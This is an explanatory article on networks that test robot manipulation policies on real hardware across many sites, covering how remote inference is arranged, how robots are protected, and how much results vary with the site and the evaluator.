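# Testing the same robot policies at many real-world sites

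## What a robot test network is and why one exists

A robot test network lets teams in different places test robot control programs on physical robots under common rules and compare their results. Some networks run the same programs at many sites, such as laboratories, offices and homes. Others keep a fleet of robots in one place and let outside teams use it over the internet. The main networks appeared between March 2025 and November 2026, and all test manipulation, which means grasping, moving and arranging objects with robot arms or hands.

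### A mug, a coaster and the basic terms

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a coaster. The program that controls the arm is its *policy*, usually a trained neural network. The policy takes in camera images, the state of the robot (such as its joint angles) and an instruction in words, and it outputs movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a closed loop in which the arm moves, the movement changes the scene, the cameras record the new scene, and the policy uses that to compute the next movement. A clumsy grasp in the first second therefore affects every later movement.

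Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it to output robot actions. They do this because the starting model has already learned a good deal about what mugs and coasters look like, and they hope this will carry over to objects and rooms that were not in the robot training data.

The mug task is a real test from *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), run in an office in Shenzhen as part of the network with the most sites so far. One attempt by one policy is a *trial*. The mug starts upright and clear of the coaster, and the policy receives the instruction and has 20 seconds to carry it out. The trial succeeds if the coaster fully supports the mug at the end, and the *success rate* is the share of trials that succeed. The *evaluator*, the person who sets up and watches the trial,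 also scores how far the policy gets: one point for lifting the mug, two for bringing it to the coaster, three for setting it down only partly supported, and four for completing the task. The *progress score* is the average of these points as a share of the maximum. It distinguishes a policy that nearly completes the task from one that never grasps the mug.

A *robot type* is a particular robot body with its cameras and gripper. For the mug task, Nguyen and colleagues used a Franka, a research arm with seven joints, in the *DROID setup*, a movable table with specified camera and gripper models that many laboratories own. A policy trained for this robot type cannot simply run on another, because its outputs are commands to particular joints. The Franka needs eight numbers at each step, the small SO-101 arm needs six, and the network's two-armed robot needs fourteen.

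Before the trials, Nguyen and colleagues *fine-tuned* five VLAs, which means they trained them further on the task to be tested. For training data, operators steered the arm through the mug task 100 times at the same site. π0.5 then succeeded in all 25 of its trials, while G0.5, trained on the same 100 demonstrations, never succeeded.

### The limits of a single laboratory

A score of 25 out of 25 means π0.5 can learn this task at this desk. Its developers built it to work in homes it had never seen, and 25 trials at one desk give little evidence of whether it can.

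A few dozen trials in one room were a fair test of older robot policies, which teams trained for one job in that room. General policies need far more. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing one VLA, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labour. Even that many trials cover only a small share of the places where people might use a general policy. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual test, a handful of tasks in a few scenes, is a poor sample of the conditions such a policy should handle. Conditions matter because, as Gao and colleagues note, recognising a new cup does not determine how to grip it, and a motion within reach of one arm may be impossible for another.

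A second difficulty is comparing results between laboratories. The outcome of a trial depends on the policy, the robot, the starting positions of the objects and the surroundings, and most teams test in a custom setting at their own institution. If one laboratory reports 80% success for its policy and another reports 60% for a different one, the gap may come from the policies, the lighting or a slightly different camera angle. Zhou and colleagues find policies so sensitive to lighting and camera angle that laboratories struggle to reproduce each other's setups even with the same objects and hardware.

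Testing in a single laboratory is still useful. A team that wants to know whether a change in training helped can run the old and new versions on the same bench, where variation between sites won't obscure the difference. But the resulting score can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of how well the policy performs in general.

### Why simulation does not settle the matter

A simulator seems to solve both problems. Every team can download the same virtual kitchen, reset it exactly after each trial, and run thousands of trials in parallel.

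Zhou and colleagues list several ways the virtual kitchen differs from the real one. Contact, collision and friction are hard to compute accurately. Even with perfect physics, someone would have to measure the friction of each surface and the delay in each motor, and some such quantities can't be measured precisely. Real cameras and joint sensors give noisy, late readings. Textures and light look different in simulation, and cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Calibration, which matches what the cameras record to where the arm actually is, drifts on a real robot but stays perfect in a simulated one unless someone deliberately adds errors. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that such factors make tests on real machines mandatory.

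Writing a task in simulation is also laborious. The blog essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* gives the example of block stacking. A real test needs some blocks from a shop, while a simulated one needs correct masses and friction, working contact physics, and code that checks for success.

Zhou and colleagues compared real trials with SIMPLER, a simulator that closely imitates particular real scenes, and found that the mismatch with reality affected some policies more than others, which changed their ranking. If the simulator had made every policy look 20 points better than it is, the ranking would still have been correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, tested ten policies both in simulation and on real robots, and one of them, InternVLA-A1, came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. This is weaker evidence of simulator error, because the simulated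 and real tasks were different by design. Chen and colleagues use their simulator for quick feedback during development and keep real robots as a separate test, which seems sensible.

### Object sets, competitions and shared robots

Researchers have wanted common tests of robot manipulation for about four decades, according to *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026), which traces the earlier attempts. One approach was to share test objects. The Columbia grasp database offered virtual shapes for simulated grasping. The Yale-CMU-Berkeley set of 2015 provided a kit of physical everyday items, with matching digital models, so that distant laboratories could work with the same objects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added standard boards for assembly tasks.

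Competitions instead brought the robots together. RoboCup began in 1997 and later added competitions for housework, logistics and disaster rescue. The Amazon Picking Challenge had robots pick and stow warehouse goods, and the DARPA Robotics Challenge, funded by the US government, had them drive vehicles and turn valves. Later projects such as the Real Robot Challenge and TOTO gave teams remote access to robots at a host institution, so the teams did not have to travel.

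Chen, Kimble and colleagues argue that each of the earlier approaches achieves at most two of three goals. *Realism* means testing on physical robots, and *accessibility* means that a broad community can take part. *Authenticity* means that all participants perform the same task with identical objects under the same protocol, and that the reported results match what happened.

Shared object sets let any group run physical tests in its own lab, but people who read a team's paper or watch its video cannot check whether the team followed the protocol. Competitions also use physical tests, and judges see every attempt, but they are expensive, tied to one place and date, and nearly impossible to repeat afterward. Simulations are cheap, open to all and exactly repeatable, but they lack realism. The ManipulationNet paper calls this trade-off an "impossible trinity".

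One proposal is to separate running a test from judging it. A central body designs object kits and sends them to groups around the world. Each group runs the task with its own robot, while software registers each attempt when it starts and records it on video. A committee then judges every video by the same criteria. Registering attempts at the start stops a group from trying thirty times and submitting only the best one.

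The argument is convincing as a description of object sets, competitions and simulators, but less convincing as a general law. When outsiders can use a robot remotely all year round, the tests run on real hardware, the host sees every trial, and taking part costs little. Chen, Kimble and colleagues count such robots among the competitions and object that central facilities are hard to scale, but the difficulty is a shortage of machines, which money can ease.

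The three goals also leave out variety. Authenticity requires identical objects and an identical protocol, but a policy meant for any kitchen needs tests in many different kitchens. RoboArena therefore gives up standard tasks and lets evaluators choose any task and scene they like. Conditions need to match only within a pair of trials, in which two policies attempt the same task one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator does not know which policy is which. ManipulationNet is better for testing whether a robot can fit a peg into a hole with 0.02 mm to spare, while RoboArena is better for finding out which of two policies copes with the varied tasks and scenes that people choose.

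### The networks since 2025

RoboArena's approach became practical only with general policies. RB2, a 2021 project, had already pooled rankings from several laboratories, but according to Atreya and colleagues, it required new training for every institution and task. If a policy works in a new room without further training, a laboratory needs only a network connection and a robot of the right type to test it.

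| Network and date | Host | Sites or robots | Robot types | What is compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEval, March 2025 | University of California, Berkeley | One institution; three automated scenes | WidowX arm | Submitted policies on five tabletop tasks | Zhou and colleagues |
| RoboArena, June 2025 | A group of universities | Seven academic institutions | Franka arm in the DROID setup | Seven policies, in blind pairs, on tasks that evaluators choose | Atreya and colleagues |
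| RoboChallenge, October 2025 | The robotics company Dexmal, with Hugging Face | One fleet of 10 robots | UR5, Franka and ARX-5 single arms; two-armed Cobot Magic Aloha | Submitters' fine-tuned policies on 30 fixed table tasks | Yakefu and colleagues |
| ManipulationNet, March 2026 | A committee; the project includes Rice University and NIST | Any registered group, on its own premises | Any robot that runs the common software ROS | Whole robot systems on identical object kits | Chen and colleagues |
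| RoboDojo, July 2026 | AI MMLab Club, a non-profit foundation | Remotely accessible robots, plus a design that others can rebuild | Three two-armed types: ARX X5, Piper, Piper X | Ten fine-tuned policies on 18 real tasks | Chen and colleagues |
| RoboColosseum, November 2026 | National University of Singapore's MAGIC Lab, Hugging Face, Singapore Embodied AI Centre, BitRobot | 124 sites | SO-101 arm, Franka in the DROID setup, two-armed YAM, Unitree G1 humanoid | Five VLAs and three frontier agents | Nguyen and colleagues |

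The *frontier agents* in the last row are general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that control a robot through a software interface.

The RoboArena and RoboColosseum networks have results from many sites. ManipulationNet is also designed for many sites, but its first published scores are baselines from a test period. Its scores also differ in that they measure the whole system, including the hardware, rather than the policy alone, because each group brings its own robot.

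AutoEval and RoboChallenge are each a single fleet of robots with many remote users. Zhou and colleagues hope that other institutions will copy their automated scenes and join them into a wider network. RoboDojo is between a single fleet and a network, because remote users can reach its robots through a cloud service and other laboratories can build the same test stand from the published design. A shared fleet makes scores comparable because all submitters use the same machines, but, as with a single laboratory, the scores still come from one place.

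The site numbers in the table count different things. RoboArena's seven are separate institutions, whose evaluators can wheel the robot's table to new scenes. RoboColosseum's 124 are places such as offices, libraries, food courts and homes, where up to 30 full-time operators hired by the project run the trials. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that volunteers can sustain work on this scale. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives some support for this, reporting that some of RoboArena's volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Testing in more places covers a wider range of lighting, furniture and objects, while involving more independent institutions makes it harder for any one party to sway the ranking. RoboArena's seven institutions may therefore protect the ranking better than a much longer list of places run by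 one organization.

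## How a policy is run on a distant robot

A policy that is putting a mug on a coaster has to turn camera images into movements many times during a 20-second trial. Engineers call this computation *inference*, and a large VLA needs a fast graphics processor for it. The processor can be beside the robot or on another continent, and different test networks put it in different places. Its location determines who holds the policy's *weights*, the learned numbers in its neural network, which a company may want to keep secret. It also determines who pays for the processor and whether a slow internet connection can spoil a trial.

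| Arrangement | Examples | Who holds the weights | Who supplies the computing | What the trial needs from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code submission | Real Robot Challenge, TOTO | Submitter and host | Host | Nothing |
| Policy server | RoboArena, RoboDojo | Submitter | Submitter | Images out, actions back |
| Remote robot | RoboChallenge | Submitter | Submitter | Images out, actions back |
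| Monitored local robot | ManipulationNet | Submitter | Submitter | Task instructions and progress reports |

### Sending the code to the host

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems ran a competition called the Real Robot Challenge in 2020 and 2021. It used eight robots, each with three fingers and nine motors around a small arena (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021, *Real Robot Challenge*). According to *Job Submission System*, a page of the competition's documentation, a team put its program in an online code repository, logged in and typed "submit". The program ran once a robot was free, and the system then emailed the team that its recordings were ready. Teams that needed extra software could upload a *container*, a file that packs a program with the libraries it depends on.

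During a run, three cameras photographed the object ten times a second. Each image went to the team's program, which was already running at the institute. The program combined the image with the joint angles and fingertip forces, computed nine motor commands and added them to a queue. Every millisecond the robot's control software took the next set of commands from the queue and applied it.

An internet connection inside this loop would make it far too slow, because at a thousand steps per second, a round trip of 100 milliseconds would take up 100 steps. Running the code at the institute removed that delay, but the program could still be slow. According to Real Robot Challenge's *Robot Interface*, the control software repeated the previous command whenever the next one was late. This does little harm when the command is a target position, because the finger goes there and stays, but a repeated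 torque command keeps the motor pushing.

Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues later offered robots of this kind for testing policies trained on recorded data (*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, 2023). The benchmark allows a policy 10 milliseconds of computing per step for a pushing task and 2 milliseconds for lifting, according to its documentation page, *Real Robot*. A policy that takes longer slows the whole control loop. The simulator waits for the policy, so a policy can do well in simulation but be too slow for the robot.

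The competition's results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2020 the robots had to move a cube, and later a narrow block, to given positions. Seven teams qualified in simulation and then made thousands of submissions, which used about 250 hours of robot time. The most successful teams relied on hand-written sequences of movements rather than machine learning. In 2021 the cube had to follow a changing series of goals, and the winning team used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error for a reward. Its policy dropped the cube more often than the runner-up's more traditional program, but moved faster and recovered quickly. The score was based on the cube's distance from its goal at every step, so the policy's speed made up for the extra drops. No team solved the last task, arranging 25 dice in a pattern.

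TOTO (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023, *Train Offline, Test Online*) used the same arrangement for a Franka arm. Submitters received 2,898 recorded attempts at scooping and pouring to train on, and sent in their policies through an online form. In a trial, the camera sent images to a workstation beside the arm, where the submitted program computed target joint angles. The arm received these at 30 steps per second. Some policies computed 50 steps at once, about 1.7 seconds of movement, and took in a new image only after the arm had carried them all out. This worked better for scooping and pouring than computing one step at a time, but the policy could not respond to anything that went wrong during those 1.7 seconds.

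An engineer supervised every run, weighed the nuts or sweets that the arm had transferred and put them back. Submitters received a video, the weight and the success rate in about 12 hours. The hosts withheld sensor recordings to discourage submitters from tuning their policies to the test.

Contributors at five institutions supplied the first policies, which showed that the procedure worked. The best one imitated recordings of successful attempts and succeeded in 83% of scooping trials and 72% of pouring trials. The Decision Transformer, a more elaborate method, never poured anything. This comparison is weak because Zhou and colleagues only had enough computing power to train that method once and the best one three times.

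When code submission fails, the cause is usually software. A program that runs on the submitter's machine may fail on the host's because a library version or the graphics processor is different. TOTO gave submitters a dummy robot interface so that they could find such errors on their own machines. Yakefu and colleagues, who built RoboChallenge, rejected code submission altogether because of this problem. They call getting a model to run correctly on someone else's premises "extremely tricky", and say that debugging is almost impossible without full access to the host's machine. In the competitions they had entered, containers had not solved the problem.

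The Real Robot Challenge and TOTO ran submitted policies well enough, but both gave submitters a standard container to build on. Those policies were also much smaller than today's vision-language-action models (VLAs), which have billions of parameters.

### Calling the submitter's server

In RoboArena, a policy's weights stay with the submitter, who runs the policy on a *server*, a computer that answers requests over the internet. Each site runs a *client*, a script on a computer connected to the robot. A central server assigns policies to evaluators, and a database stores the results.

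A session starts when an evaluator's client requests two policies. The central server picks them at random and returns only their internet addresses, which keeps the comparison blind. The evaluator arranges the scene and types an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster". The client then sends a camera image, the robot's state and the instruction to the first address. The policy there computes a movement, which its server returns to the client, and the client passes it to the arm. This cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out. After the second policy has run, the client uploads the scores, along with recordings of all images and actions.

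Because the computing happens elsewhere, a site can use any computer with an internet connection, and several sites can share one policy server. Atreya and colleagues say submitters benefit too, because they can make sure their policy has enough computing power and runs as intended.

Running the policy remotely adds delay, since every image has to travel to the submitter and every action has to travel back. Atreya and colleagues found this delay negligible in practice for the static tasks they usually test, in which objects stay where they are until the robot moves them. But if the delay were a fifth of a second, a ball rolling at half a metre per second would move ten centimetres in that time. The finding should therefore not be applied to catching, conveyor belts or handing things to people. Atreya and colleagues accept that more dynamic tasks may need at least part of the inference to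 run at the site.

Delay also makes scores harder to interpret. Two policies being compared may run on different processors at different distances from the robot, so their scores reflect the processor and connection as well as the policy. This probably matters little for static tasks. But a policy that does well on a large remote server could be too slow on the small computer inside a household robot.

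A policy server can go offline, and a site can lose its connection during a trial. RoboArena's central server cancels an evaluation after a time limit and tracks which policies are still available. Evaluators can work at any time of day, so a submitter has to keep the policy server running for as long as the policy is in the pool.

RoboDojo also uses policy servers. Chen and colleagues let submitters keep their weights and code private during development, while the official client at the robot communicates with the submitter's server. Submitters must release the weights and code to get a verified place on the leaderboard. RoboDojo supplies a common interface, XPolicyLab, with standard functions for passing in observations, returning actions and resetting the policy between trials. Developers adapt a policy to XPolicyLab once and can then test that policy in the simulator and on the real robots.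 Chen and colleagues have adapted 30 policies.

In RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues run a policy either on a laptop at the site, which has an RTX 5090 graphics processor, or on a remote server. A routing server manages both options. The team measured the delay from inference and communication to check that both were fast enough. The frontier agents can't run on the laptop because the project reaches them through their makers' online interfaces.

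RoboColosseum's VLAs are some evidence that large policies can run on someone else's premises. However, RoboColosseum's own team installed and fine-tuned them, using each developer's published code. Yakefu and colleagues had a different situation in mind, in which the host has to get software from hundreds of strangers to run.

### Letting the submitter call the robot

Yakefu and colleagues reject policy servers too. Their simpler objection is that many computers have no public internet address. A home or university router often shares one address among all the machines behind it (network address translation), so an outside program normally cannot start a connection to any of them. A submitter could rent a server with a public address, but that adds cost and work.

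A policy server receives an image and returns an action. The other objection, from Yakefu and colleagues, is that this ties submitters to stop-and-compute control, in which the robot pauses while the policy computes. Some newer methods compute the next stretch of movement while the arm is still carrying out the previous one. To join the two smoothly, the submitter's program needs the exact times when the camera took the image and when each action will start.

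RoboChallenge therefore makes the robot the server, and the submitter's program calls it. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The program sends a *capture request*. The robot's computer returns colour images, depth images and joint positions, all with precise time stamps.
2. The policy computes one or more actions on the submitter's own machine.
3. The program posts these actions to a queue at the robot, stating how long each should last.
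4. The robot carries out the actions in the order in which they arrived (first in, first out) and reports how many are still waiting. The submitter cannot withdraw an action once it is in the queue.

Capture requests and actions are independent of each other, so the program can fetch a new image while the arm is moving.

The queue hides some of the delay, but not all of it. Suppose the queue holds $Q$ seconds of movement when the camera takes an image, and the actions computed from that image arrive $D$ seconds later. If the program posts nothing else in the meantime, the arm starts on the new actions after

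$$\max(Q, D)$$

seconds. With half a second of movement in the queue and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the arm never pauses. But if the mug has just slipped, the arm carries on with the old plan for half a second before it does anything about it. With only 0.1 seconds in the queue, the response comes after 0.2 seconds, and the arm stands idle for half of that time. A submitter can trade smooth movement against quick reactions, but no queue length brings the reaction time below $D$. For the mug, either choice would probably do. To catch a falling mug, the processor has to be near the robot.

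The submitter also has to have a processor ready when the robot is free. RoboChallenge announces when each test is expected to start and which model to load, so submitters can use their processors for other work until a few minutes before. If a robot fails, the hosts cancel the running test, repair the robot and then resume the job. Yakefu and colleagues report that their ARX-5 and two-armed Aloha robots fail much more often than the sturdier UR5 and Franka arms, but are also much cheaper. The main weakness of running policies this way is that the host cannot check what is producing the actions, which might be a different model from the one named, or even a person.

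### Using the submitter's own robot

In ManipulationNet, the team being tested owns the robot, the weights and the processor. The team's camera sends images to the team's computer, which sends actions back to the arm, all within the same room. ManipulationNet provides the objects and a client program that connects the team's robot software to a central server, delivers the instructions and records the run.

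The *General* page of ManipulationNet's user guide sets out the procedure. The team enters a secret code that identifies the team and the task, practises with an offline version of the client and checks its connection. When an official attempt begins, the server generates a one-time code. The team writes this code on a sheet of paper and keeps the paper in view of the camera throughout, which ties the video to that attempt. The camera must record at least 25 frames a second. The client passes each instruction to the robot, and the robot's software reports when it has finished or skipped it. The attempt ends when nothing is left to do, when time runs out or when the team stops it.

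A slow connection may briefly delay the next instruction, but it can't disturb a grasp. This is the only arrangement suited to fast tasks that also leaves the weights with the submitter. It also allows people to help, where the task permits. A team declares in advance whether the robot will work alone, a person may give high-level help such as confirming that a step is complete, or a person will steer the robot directly. The client has a function for logging such help.

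The team repairs the arm if it breaks, but when the host is absent, a camera or connection failure may leave the committee without a usable record even if the robot finishes the task perfectly. Teams have a limited number of official attempts each week, so a practice run with the client is worthwhile.

### Protecting robots from untested policies

Under every arrangement except ManipulationNet's, the host lets a stranger's program move its robot. The simplest precaution is a format check. RoboArena tests whether a new policy server accepts the expected inputs and returns outputs of the expected form, and TOTO's dummy interface let submitters run a similar check themselves. Such a check will catch a policy that returns six numbers for a robot that needs eight, but it may miss one that returns eight numbers with the wrong meaning, such as changes in the joint angles instead of the angles themselves.

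RoboArena therefore adds a trial period, in which a specially trained evaluator runs the new policy on a few tasks in a few scenes and steps in if the arm is about to do damage. Atreya and colleagues compare this person to the test driver of an autonomous vehicle. Only policies that pass enter the general pool available to other evaluators.

The trial period should catch policies that are dangerous most of the time, but it is much less likely to catch one that swings the arm wildly only in an unusual scene that an evaluator sets up later. Policy servers add another risk, because the trained evaluator approves whatever is running at an address that day, and the submitter can load something else there the next week.

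The Real Robot Challenge relied on software instead of a person to protect the robots. Teams first had to do well in simulation. On the real robots, the control software checked every command before applying it. It kept the joints within their permitted range, damped movements that were too fast, and limited torque to prevent collision damage and overheating. The command that reached the motors could therefore differ from the one the team had sent, and the interface let teams read both. Bauer and colleagues report hundreds of hours of unsupervised operation with almost no hardware or software failures. That is a good record, but these robots were built to survive unpredictable programs, and their fingers work inside an arena 39 centimetres across, a much smaller area than an arm on a movable table in an office can reach.

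RoboChallenge chooses only types of robot that either have built-in safety limits, for example on force or torque, or are too weak to injure the operator or damage objects easily. Such limits make a collision less harmful, but an arm can still push a full mug off a table without exceeding them.

The networks still depend on someone watching for that sort of accident. RoboDojo's test stand has an emergency stop on its touchscreen, and RoboColosseum's evaluators may end any trial that threatens the robot or the objects around it. On a drawer task for the two-armed robot, they stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial for safety reasons.

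## How much results change with the site and the evaluator

When a laboratory tests the same policy twice on the same task, the two success rates usually differ. Part of the difference is chance, and the rest comes from changes between the tests, such as where the evaluator put a mug or how much daylight fell on the table. Either effect can produce a gap of 20 percentage points between two equally good policies, so anyone comparing policies needs to know how large both effects are.

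### Chance in small numbers of trials

Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 50% on the mug task, meaning it would succeed in half of a very long series of trials. In only ten trials, it has about a one in three chance of succeeding three times or fewer, or seven times or more.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. One common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of trials $n$:

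$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Five successes in ten trials give an interval from 24% to 76%. Fifty in a hundred give 40% to 60%.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to tell apart policies whose success rates differ by less than 10 points. That looks like too few. For two policies that each succeed about 50% of the time, the measured difference after 100 trials each has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a true gap of 10 points four times out of five takes nearly 400 trials per policy.

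A simpler formula, which uses only $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, gives a standard error of zero when a policy always succeeds or always fails, even though uncertainty remains. π0.5 put the mug on the coaster in all 25 of its trials, which Nguyen and colleagues report as 100% with a standard error of 0.0. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 87% to 100%. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) prefers the Wilson interval for this reason, since many of its policies rarely succeed. G0.5 scored 0 out of 25 on the mug task, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, so chance cannot explain the gap between G0.5 and π0.5.

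Most gaps are much smaller. Gao and colleagues warn that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance, and the Wilson intervals of 39% to 78% and 48% to 85% overlap widely. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) points out that overlapping intervals are commonly mistaken for proof that two policies are equal, and it tests the differences between policies directly.

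These calculations all assume that trials are independent and that the chance of success stays the same throughout. Robot trials often break both assumptions.

### Evaluators and starting positions

Yakefu and colleagues write that, in their experience, a measured success rate can change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same objects, task and model. They give no data for this remark, but chance is a very unlikely explanation. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a score of zero out of ten followed by ten out of ten would happen about once in a million attempts.

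They suspected the evaluators, who choose the objects and put them in their starting positions. To find out, they took two tasks, each with a model trained for it, and had three kinds of people run the trials:

- *Experienced* evaluators had collected the demonstrations for training the model. Their instructions were to place the objects as they had in those demonstrations.
- *Uninformed* evaluators had never seen the task. They read the instruction and started testing.
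- *Result-seeking* evaluators were the models' own developers, who tried to get the highest success rate they could.

Success rates differed considerably between the groups of evaluators, even with what Yakefu and colleagues consider enough trials. The result-seeking evaluators got better results. The uninformed evaluators got less stable results because they did not know how far to vary the positions and tended to favour some. The experienced evaluators came closer to a fair test, but people find it hard to reproduce a spread of positions from memory.

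Yakefu and colleagues then plotted where one result-seeking evaluator had put a box, and marked each trial as a success or a failure. The evaluator had found and kept reusing positions and angles at which the policy usually succeeded, although the placements looked random. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect".

An evaluator's choice of where to place objects can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when the box is on the left half of the table and 10% of the time when it is on the right. An evaluator who uses both halves equally will measure about 50%, while one who puts the box on the left in four trials out of five will measure about 74%. Running more trials with the same four-to-one split won't correct this bias, because it will only narrow the confidence interval around 74%.

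The experiment covers only two tasks. It also can't separate the effect of motive from that of knowledge, because the result-seeking evaluators differed from the others in both. But the effect doesn't require bad intent, since the uninformed evaluators also found good and bad spots by accident. Matching each scene to a reference image, as RoboChallenge now does, gave steadier results than even the experienced evaluators got.

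*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a similar effect. Two policies each folded a T-shirt from five starting positions, five times per position. The first succeeded in 72% of its trials and the second in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the positions, but from the other two, the first succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials and the second in 5 of 10. If an evaluator had tested one policy mainly from the easy positions and the other mainly from the hard ones, either policy could have looked far better than the other.

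Evaluators also decide when a trial ends and whether it counts as a success. Three researchers who worked with Kress-Gazit watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one a success. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tests policies on a set of low-cost arms, let each operator decide when to stop a trial, so a patient operator may record a success in a trial that another would have stopped earlier.

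### The same tasks in two laboratories

*RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran the same tasks in two laboratories, whereas RoboChallenge's experiment changed the people and kept the robots in one place. RB2 compared five learning methods on four tasks loosely based on a clinical test of hand function: pouring 50 grams of almonds into a cup, scooping food from a bowl, unzipping a lunchbox and pushing a block into the matching hole of a children's toy.

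The same pouring experiment gave results that differed by 20% between two laboratories. Both used a Franka arm, but one arm stood on a pedestal and the other on a custom table, and the cameras were set up differently. Part of the difference in results may come from training, because RB2 required new training at every institution.

Dasari and colleagues conclude that absolute scores are meaningless outside the laboratory that produced them, because no laboratory can reproduce another's conditions exactly. But methods tested in the same laboratory face the same conditions, and a better method should rank higher in most laboratories. They therefore ranked the methods within each laboratory and combined the rankings into a global one. Methods shared a rank if a statistical test could not distinguish them.

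The top and bottom of the ranking were consistent across the two laboratories. Open-loop imitation, which takes one image and computes the whole movement from it, came first or joint first on every task. A reinforcement-learning method that used only recorded data always came last. The middle of the ranking was less consistent. On the lunchbox, closed-loop imitation, which takes a new image at every step, came second in one laboratory and joint first in the other, yet it is fourth in the combined ranking. A variant with a memory did no better in either laboratory but is joint first overall. Two laboratories are too few to determine how such methods rank.

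Yakefu and colleagues use *stability* for how consistent a policy's score is across repeated tests, and *fairness* for how consistent the ranking of several policies is. A test can be fair without being stable if a change in conditions raises or lowers all scores together.

Pooling local rankings depends on policies ranking similarly at each site, which they do not always do. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, trained policies to plug a network cable into a socket with a five-fingered robot hand, then moved the robot to a different site. A policy that uses three-dimensional points from a depth camera succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials before the move and 9 out of 10 after it. A policy that uses ordinary colour images had only three trials at the new site. It pulled the connector out of its first socket once and never plugged it in. Three failures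 are weak evidence, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%. Still, they suggest that a move can hurt one policy much more than another, in which case rankings may differ between sites.

### Physical differences between sites

A robot needs the positions of objects relative to its arm, and a small calibration error shifts all of them. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) measured how such errors affected two policies that used a real Franka arm to assemble a peg, a gear and a nut. The experimenters added random position errors, varying their typical size, and ran 90 trials per policy at each size. One policy had no cameras and relied on the positions it received, while the other also used cameras and force readings.

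| Typical position error | Success without cameras | Success with cameras and force readings |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| 1 mm | 85.6% | 91.1% |
| 2.5 mm | 68.9% | 85.6% |
| 5 mm | 34.4% | 83.3% |

These two policies would look about equally good at a well-calibrated site but would be 49 points apart at a site with typical errors of 5 mm. Errors of this size matter a great deal when fitting a peg into a hole, but probably much less when placing a mug on a coaster.

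Cameras also move over time. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that general policies in earlier studies were usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. In their own 2,331 trials, they varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint. They warn that a small random sample of such conditions can, by chance, contain mostly conditions where the policy does well or mostly ones where it does badly.

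The evidence on how lighting affects policies is mixed. Yakefu and colleagues altered and partly covered the camera images from one moment of a typical run, and the movements that the VLAs computed hardly changed. They therefore do not correct for changes in daylight or slow camera drift, which they expect a good policy to cope with. But a policy can compute a similar movement from one altered image and still fail over a whole trial. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, changed lighting cut the success of one image-based policy from 4 out of 10 trials to 1 out of 16. The success of a similar policy, whose vision network was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, fell less, from 9 out of 10 to 8 out of 13. Both models were much smaller than the VLAs, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but they suggest that tolerance of lighting has to be tested for each policy.

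In ArmnetBench, a carton of eye drops and a velcro cable tie also deteriorated during testing, which may have changed the difficulty of their tasks. At one test stand, a camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2. ArmnetBench did not measure the effect of either problem, but a camera misaligned for only some policies can distort their ranking even when they all perform the same task at the same stand.

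Two robots of the same model can also differ in their hardware, calibration and movements, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) notes. For this reason, its final tests used two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials per robot for each combination of policy and task.

The most striking measured change has no identified cause. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested their first T-shirt policy from four of the original starting positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from these positions, but it failed in all eight new trials. If its true success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400. They noticed the change only because they had recorded the original positions and could recreate them.

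### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement science has separate terms for variation within a site and between sites. In ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, *repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same operator repeats a measurement in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and within a short time. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure identical items by the same method, each with its own operators and equipment.

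Results from different sites vary for both reasons, so the two variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{reproducibility}} = \sigma^2_{\text{between sites}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within site}}$$

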